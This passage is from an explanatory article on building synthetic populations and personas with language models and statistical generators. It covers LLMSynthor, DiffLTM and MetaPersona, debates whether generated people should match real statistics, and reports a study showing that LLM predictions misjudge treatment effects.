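The prose in the personas may also introduce errors. NVIDIA instructs the language model to avoid stereotypes, but the model still generates details such as how a cleaner handles money or what a mechanic hopes for. The drift in the simulated elections suggests that these details can change how a persona answers questions, even when its underlying facts are right.

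### Correcting a population as it grows

Researchers often have published tables but no individual records to draw from. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSynthor*, use a language model to build a population that matches such tables. The method works as follows:

1. Start with no people and a set of target tables, such as education by occupation.
2. Ask the language model which attributes are likely to depend on each other, and choose the target tables to match.
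3. Count how often each combination occurs among the people generated so far.
4. For each combination, subtract the generated share from the target share. A positive result means that there are too few such people.
5. Show the language model these gaps and ask for a few proposals. Each proposal gives a value or a range for every attribute, and the number of people to create.
6. Have ordinary software create those people, choosing numbers at random within the ranges, and add them to the population.
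7. Return to step 3. In the tests, the researchers repeated the loop 100 times, with five proposals each time.

The language model therefore plans groups of people instead of generating them one by one. The method can only add people, so when one group is too large, it adds people to the others. The table shows this method applied to the invented population of 1,000 workers from earlier sections, in which the link between education and job is too strong.

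| Group (invented figures) | Target share | People so far | People to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates in professional jobs | 24% | 351 | 31 |
| Graduates in office jobs | 10% | 40 | 119 |
| Graduates in manual jobs | 6% | 9 | 87 |
| Others in professional jobs | 12% | 19 | 172 |
| Others in office jobs | 18% | 103 | 184 |
| Others in manual jobs | 30% | 478 | 0 |

Correcting this population takes 593 new people. Starting with an empty population, as LLMSynthor does, avoids most of this work because errors have less time to build up.

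An easier repair is to keep the original 1,000 people and weight them. Each of the nine graduates in manual jobs would count as 6.7 people, which would restore their share to 6 percent. But nine invented people would then represent 60, and weighting would not work if the model had generated no graduates in manual jobs.

Tang and colleagues tested LLMSynthor with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on about 15,000 South Carolina households from the American Community Survey. They compared it with three specialised statistical methods on 16 questions a policymaker might ask. Its mean relative error on employment was 0.20, against 0.27 for the best of the other methods, and on equity it was 0.25 against 4.23. One of the other methods did better on mobility. About 13 percent of LLMSynthor's households broke a basic rule, such as including someone too young for their level of education, compared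 with at least 58 percent for the other methods. Tang and colleagues don't report the links between schooling, jobs and pay separately.

A second test, on 2,000 artificial shop purchases, shows why plausible records are not enough. Without the correction loop, a language model generated no purchases that broke the researchers' plausibility rules, although 0.6 percent of the reference purchases did. But 44 percent of its purchases would have had to change product category to match the reference data, compared with 1 percent for LLMSynthor.

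The loop can correct only the links in its target tables. Tang and colleagues calculated their targets from individual records, so they could make any table they needed. A user with only two-way tables would have to rely on the language model's estimate of how much graduate waiters earn, and the method is supposed to correct such estimates.

### Training on individual records

Individual records can solve this problem because they contain each person's education, occupation and income. Bhatt and colleagues trained DiffLTM, a diffusion model rather than a language model, on census records, and it kept the link between schooling and pay almost exactly.

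It is also accurate in small groups for attributes other than pay. Bhatt and colleagues took every group that shares one attribute, such as the people in one occupation, and compared the distributions of all its other attributes with the real ones. The average similarity was 95.4 out of 100, with small and large groups weighted equally, and 93.9 for groups that make up less than 5 percent of the records. Each score covers one attribute at a time within a group, so the scores don't test every combination of three attributes.

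The model did not appear to copy its training data, which matters when artificial records replace confidential ones. The typical generated person was no closer to a real person in the training data than a real person from outside that data was. This comparison uses a median, so it could miss a few copied records.

Bhatt and colleagues also used the method to estimate what low-paid workers in Arizona would have earned if the state had not raised its minimum wage in 2017. They trained a version on wage records from 2010 to 2019, leaving out Arizona from 2017 onwards, and then generated Arizona workers for the omitted years. Nobody can check that estimate directly, but in Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage did not change, the same procedure closely predicted the real wages the researchers had held back. They describe this work as preliminary.

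DiffLTM produces only rows of data, so a persona collection would still need a language model to write the prose. DiffLTM also needs a large set of individual records, such as the roughly 489,000 in the wage study. Researchers could instead train language models on survey records, but this remedy is much less certain. SSDataBench reports preliminary gains from training on social science data, while a small attempt by Plečko and colleagues brought no gain on harder questions.

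### Building people from published research

Census records don't include attributes such as trust in institutions or the habit of thinking carefully. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes these from published research. It uses GPT-5.2 to extract variables and the relationships between them from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of people. For a new task, the system finds relevant studies, selects a few attributes that those studies link to the outcome, and assigns each person values that depend on their demographics.

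The demographics come from whole census records, which keep the real combinations. MetaPersona would therefore get the links between education, occupation and income from the census, and the published findings supply only what is added to the demographics. In the tests, though, the demographics came from real survey participants, whose answers the researchers compared with the simulated ones.

Ye and colleagues tested MetaPersona with three models on three subjects. It predicted how well people recognise false headlines more accurately than all three simpler methods with every model. It also did well on programmers' attitudes towards AI tools. Results for support for income redistribution were mixed, and with GPT-5.2 MetaPersona did not come first on any accuracy measure. The table shows how strongly education predicted that support when GPT-5.2 answered.

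| Source of the answers | Correlation between education and support |
|---|---|
| Real survey | 0.043 |
| Personas with demographics only | 0.107 |
| MetaPersona | 0.123 |
| Personas with an invented life story | 0.147 |
| Personas with traits guessed by the model | 0.152 |

Every method made education at least twice as important as it really is, and the personas with the least added detail came closest. The demographics were real, so the exaggeration arose when the researchers added traits or when GPT-5.2 answered the question.

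One likely weakness is that abstracts rarely include the size of an effect or the distribution of an attribute. GPT-5.2 estimates these missing values, so part of the supposedly empirical structure still comes from a language model. Abstracts also emphasise a study's main positive findings, which could make weak links look stronger than they are.

### Should generated people match reality?

The case for accuracy is strongest when generated people stand in for real ones. A bank that tests a loan application on personas without low-paid graduates may build a form that fails real customers. Removing an unfair difference from the data can also hide it. A researcher studying pay discrimination will find none in artificial records where men and women earn the same. Meyer and Corneil add that models trained on data with the wrong demographics learn to over-represent some groups and under-represent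 others. Official statistics also give everyone the same standard to check against, whereas developers may disagree about what an ideal workforce looks like.

The argument against restoring the real relationships is that the statistics reflect discrimination and unequal schooling as well as people's choices. A generator that copies them repeats the effects without the history behind them, and readers may come to see those effects as natural. A novel isn't meant to be a sample of the population, so a surgeon who grew up poor is not an error in it. A careers leaflet is meant to show teenagers what they could do, and copying the current workforce would repeat the pattern the leaflet might be trying to change.

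Copying could also slow change through later models. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), NVIDIA uses its US personas in training data for Nemotron 3 Super, one of its language models. If developers keep reusing a dataset based on one year's workforce, new models may still learn those proportions after the real ones have changed.

The two sides disagree mainly about differences that a model reproduces at their true size, because neither has a reason to defend exaggerated ones. Gemini's personas were more varied than those of other models, but nearly all its housekeepers were Hispanic, which is both inaccurate and a stereotype. A generated population with hardly any graduates in manual jobs has the same two faults. Adding the missing people makes the data more accurate and weakens the stereotype.

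Anyone who departs from the statistics should do so on purpose and tell users. Post-training seems to have produced a large surplus of female engineers but few female electricians, which is probably not a combination anyone chose. Bae calls a mismatch "a fidelity signal, not a fairness verdict", because you can't tell from the output whether a developer meant to counter a stereotype or made a mistake. NVIDIA presents its US personas as matching official statistics, so by that standard a construction workforce in which half the labourers are women is an error, even if people might welcome such a workforce.

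What should match therefore depends on the use.

| Use | What should match reality | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and product tests | All the links, in the population the user wants to study | The number of people from small groups, if weights correct for it |
| Records that replace confidential data | All the links, including unfair pay gaps | Details that could identify a real person |
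| Salary advice | The going rate for the job and experience | Pay gaps between equally qualified men and women |
| Careers material | The qualifications a job needs and what it pays | Who does the job |
| Fiction | Whatever the story needs to be believable | Everything else |

Some real relationships can be restored while others are not. For example, a careers leaflet can show a higher share of women among electricians than there is today, but inventing a higher salary for them would mislead the teenagers it is meant to help.

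### Predicting how people react

Many users want to know how people would respond to something new, such as a lower price or a grant for training. A realistic population may not be enough for this. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Participants received either one of 11 interventions, such as information about the scientific consensus, or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and effort in a task that earned money for planting trees.

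The effect of an intervention is the difference in outcomes between people who received it and people who didn't. A model can get both groups nearly right and still get the effect wrong. Suppose support for a policy is 58 percent without a message and 62 percent with it. A model that predicts 60 percent for both groups is only two points off each time, but its predictions imply that the message has no effect.

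In the experiment, the language models' predictions of individual answers were only 7 percent less accurate than those of two simple statistical models, but their errors in estimating the effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between errors in individual answers and errors in effects was only 0.10. Li and Ji also chose the prompt that gave the most accurate individual answers, as a user without experimental results might do. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

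Part of the problem was again that one link was too strong. The correlation between people's belief in climate change and their effort in the tree-planting task was only 0.11, but it was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's predictions. The predictions seem to rest on the assumption that people who are concerned will also act.

The study covers one subject and three small, older models. Its main measure of realism is the error for each individual. Guesses close to the average do well on this measure, so it can favour a population with too little variety. A test based on joint distributions might predict the effects better. But the profiles, including education, came from real participants, so invented backgrounds can't explain the errors. Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to decide which ideas are worth testing, and then testing those on people.
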